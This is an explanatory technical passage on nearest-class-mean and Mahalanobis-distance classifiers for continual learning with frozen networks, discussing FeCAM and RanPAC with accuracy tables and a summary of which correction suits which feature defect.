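In *FeCAM*, Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on 50 classes of CIFAR-100, froze it, and added the other 50. Euclidean distance classified the trained classes very well but did much worse on the new ones, where Mahalanobis distance was far more accurate. The new classes' covariance matrices had larger and more uneven singular values, so their clusters were wider and less round.

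This difference comes from the training objective. The loss and weight decay shrink the spread within each source class in every direction, so a source cluster can lie many standard deviations from the nearest boundary, where the boundary's angle hardly matters. The loss never penalised variation between images of a new class, so the shape of that variation depends on what the network learned from the other classes.

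Clusters of new classes also differ from one another, which suggests giving each class its own covariance matrix. The boundaries then become curved, and the Mahalanobis distance to a class with a large covariance tends to be small even for inputs that are more probable under another class. In one dimension, let A have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let B have mean 10 and standard deviation 10. An input at 2 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4 to A and 0.64 to B, although it is nearly twice as probable under A. For normal clusters, the correct rule adds the logarithm of the determinant of each covariance matrix. Goswami and colleagues leave this term out and instead rescale each matrix so that its diagonal entries are 1.

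They also take the square root of each feature to make its distribution less skewed, and they apply shrinkage to the covariance matrix. Shrinkage adds a multiple of the average variance to the diagonal entries and a multiple of the average covariance to the others. Without it the matrix may have no inverse. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class, too few for a 512 × 512 covariance matrix to be invertible. The table shows the average accuracy over a sequence that starts with 50 classes and adds ten at a time.

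| Distance, with one covariance matrix per class | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 64.8% | 72.2% |
| Ordinary distance, square roots | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis, no adjustments | 29.7% | 45.1% |
| Mahalanobis, shrinkage | 59.3% | 56.9% |
| Mahalanobis, square roots and shrinkage | 62.8% | 67.3% |
| Mahalanobis, square roots, shrinkage and rescaled matrices | 70.9% | 78.3% |

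The unadjusted version does far worse than the plain NCM rule even on the ImageNet classes, which have 1,300 images each, so a shortage of images cannot be the whole reason. The large effect of rescaling suggests that the unequal sizes of the clusters also matter. One adjusted matrix shared by all classes gave 68.8% and 75.8%. On CIFAR-100, the square roots, the shared matrix and the separate matrices each add about 2 points.

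The correction helped more when the pretraining was less relevant to the task. With a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, it raised the average accuracy from 83.7% to 85.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 55.7% to 63.7% on ImageNet-R. With a smaller transformer whose pretraining left out the 389 ImageNet classes most like those of CIFAR-100, the correction raised the final accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 10 points.

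### One matrix for all the classes

Separate matrices take a lot of memory. With 512 features, a symmetric covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, about 256 times as many as a class mean. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, keep a single matrix for all classes, $G=\sum hh^\top$, summed over every training image, together with the sum $c_y$ of the features of each class. The score of class $y$ is

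$$h^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}c_y .$$

This is the ridge-regression head that Galanti and colleagues used in their few-shot tests. Because $G$ and $c_y$ are sums, a system can add the images in any order, delete them afterwards, and still get the same head as if it had seen all the classes at once. The table compares this head with the NCM rule, which here used angles, and with a linear probe trained on all classes together. All three use the same frozen vision transformer.

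| Dataset | Class means | Means corrected with $G$ | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2% | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool ImageNet models) | 49.3% | 54.4% | 56.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.7% |
| OmniBenchmark (mixed subjects) | 73.1% | 73.1% | 78.5% |
| VTAB (mixed tasks) | 88.4% | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| Cars | 37.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |

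The correction closes most of the gap to the probe on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-A, but none of it on OmniBenchmark. The 25-point gain on Cars suggests that the features distinguish car models, but only in directions where they vary little compared with other directions. These directions contribute little to ordinary distance, and the matrix inverse increases their weight. The corrected means also beat the probe on Cars and VTAB. Since the corrected means and the probe are both linear heads on the same features, the probe cannot have been the best linear head on those datasets, and the comparison understates how much information the features contain.

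McDonnell and colleagues attribute the gain to removing correlations between class means. On ImageNet-R, the means of different classes were on average more than twice as correlated as on the ImageNet training data, so an image was similar to the means of many wrong classes as well as its own. The correction removed most of this correlation and raised training accuracy from 64% to 75%.

Their full method multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix with 10,000 outputs and applies a nonlinear function before computing the sums. The outputs depend on combinations of features, so the boundaries can curve in the original space. This raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.1% to 78.2% on OmniBenchmark. Without the nonlinear function, the random matrix did not help.

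### Matching the correction to the defect

| Defect | Correction | Where it gave a clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lengths differ between images | Scale features to length one | One labelled example per class, network trained with an ordinary head |
| Class means differ in length and the head has no biases | Scale the means, or restore the biases | Imprinted heads, 67.7% to about 87% |
| All features share a large common component | Subtract the source average before scaling | One labelled example per class |
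| Spread is uneven in the same way for all classes | Whiten with a shared covariance, or use a ridge head | New classes unlike the source classes, such as Cars |
| Spread differs from class to class | One covariance matrix per class, with shrinkage and rescaling | New classes with hundreds of images each |
| A class has several clusters | Several means per class | Merged classes, with at least 50 to 200 images per class |
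| Feature map changes as classes arrive | Recompute the means from stored images | Many small steps |

The number of labelled images limits the choice of correction. In a 5-way 5-shot task, the covariance matrix is estimated from 25 images after subtracting five estimated class means, so it has variation in at most 20 directions out of 512 or more. Goswami and colleagues increased the shrinkage a hundredfold for such tasks, so the measured covariance contributes little. Scaling and centring are safer for these tasks because they need no estimates from the new classes.

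None of these corrections changes the features. On Cars, McDonnell and colleagues reached 66.0% accuracy with frozen features and random projections, and 77.5% after also adapting the network slightly to the first batch of classes. Retraining the whole transformer on all the classes together reached 86.9%.
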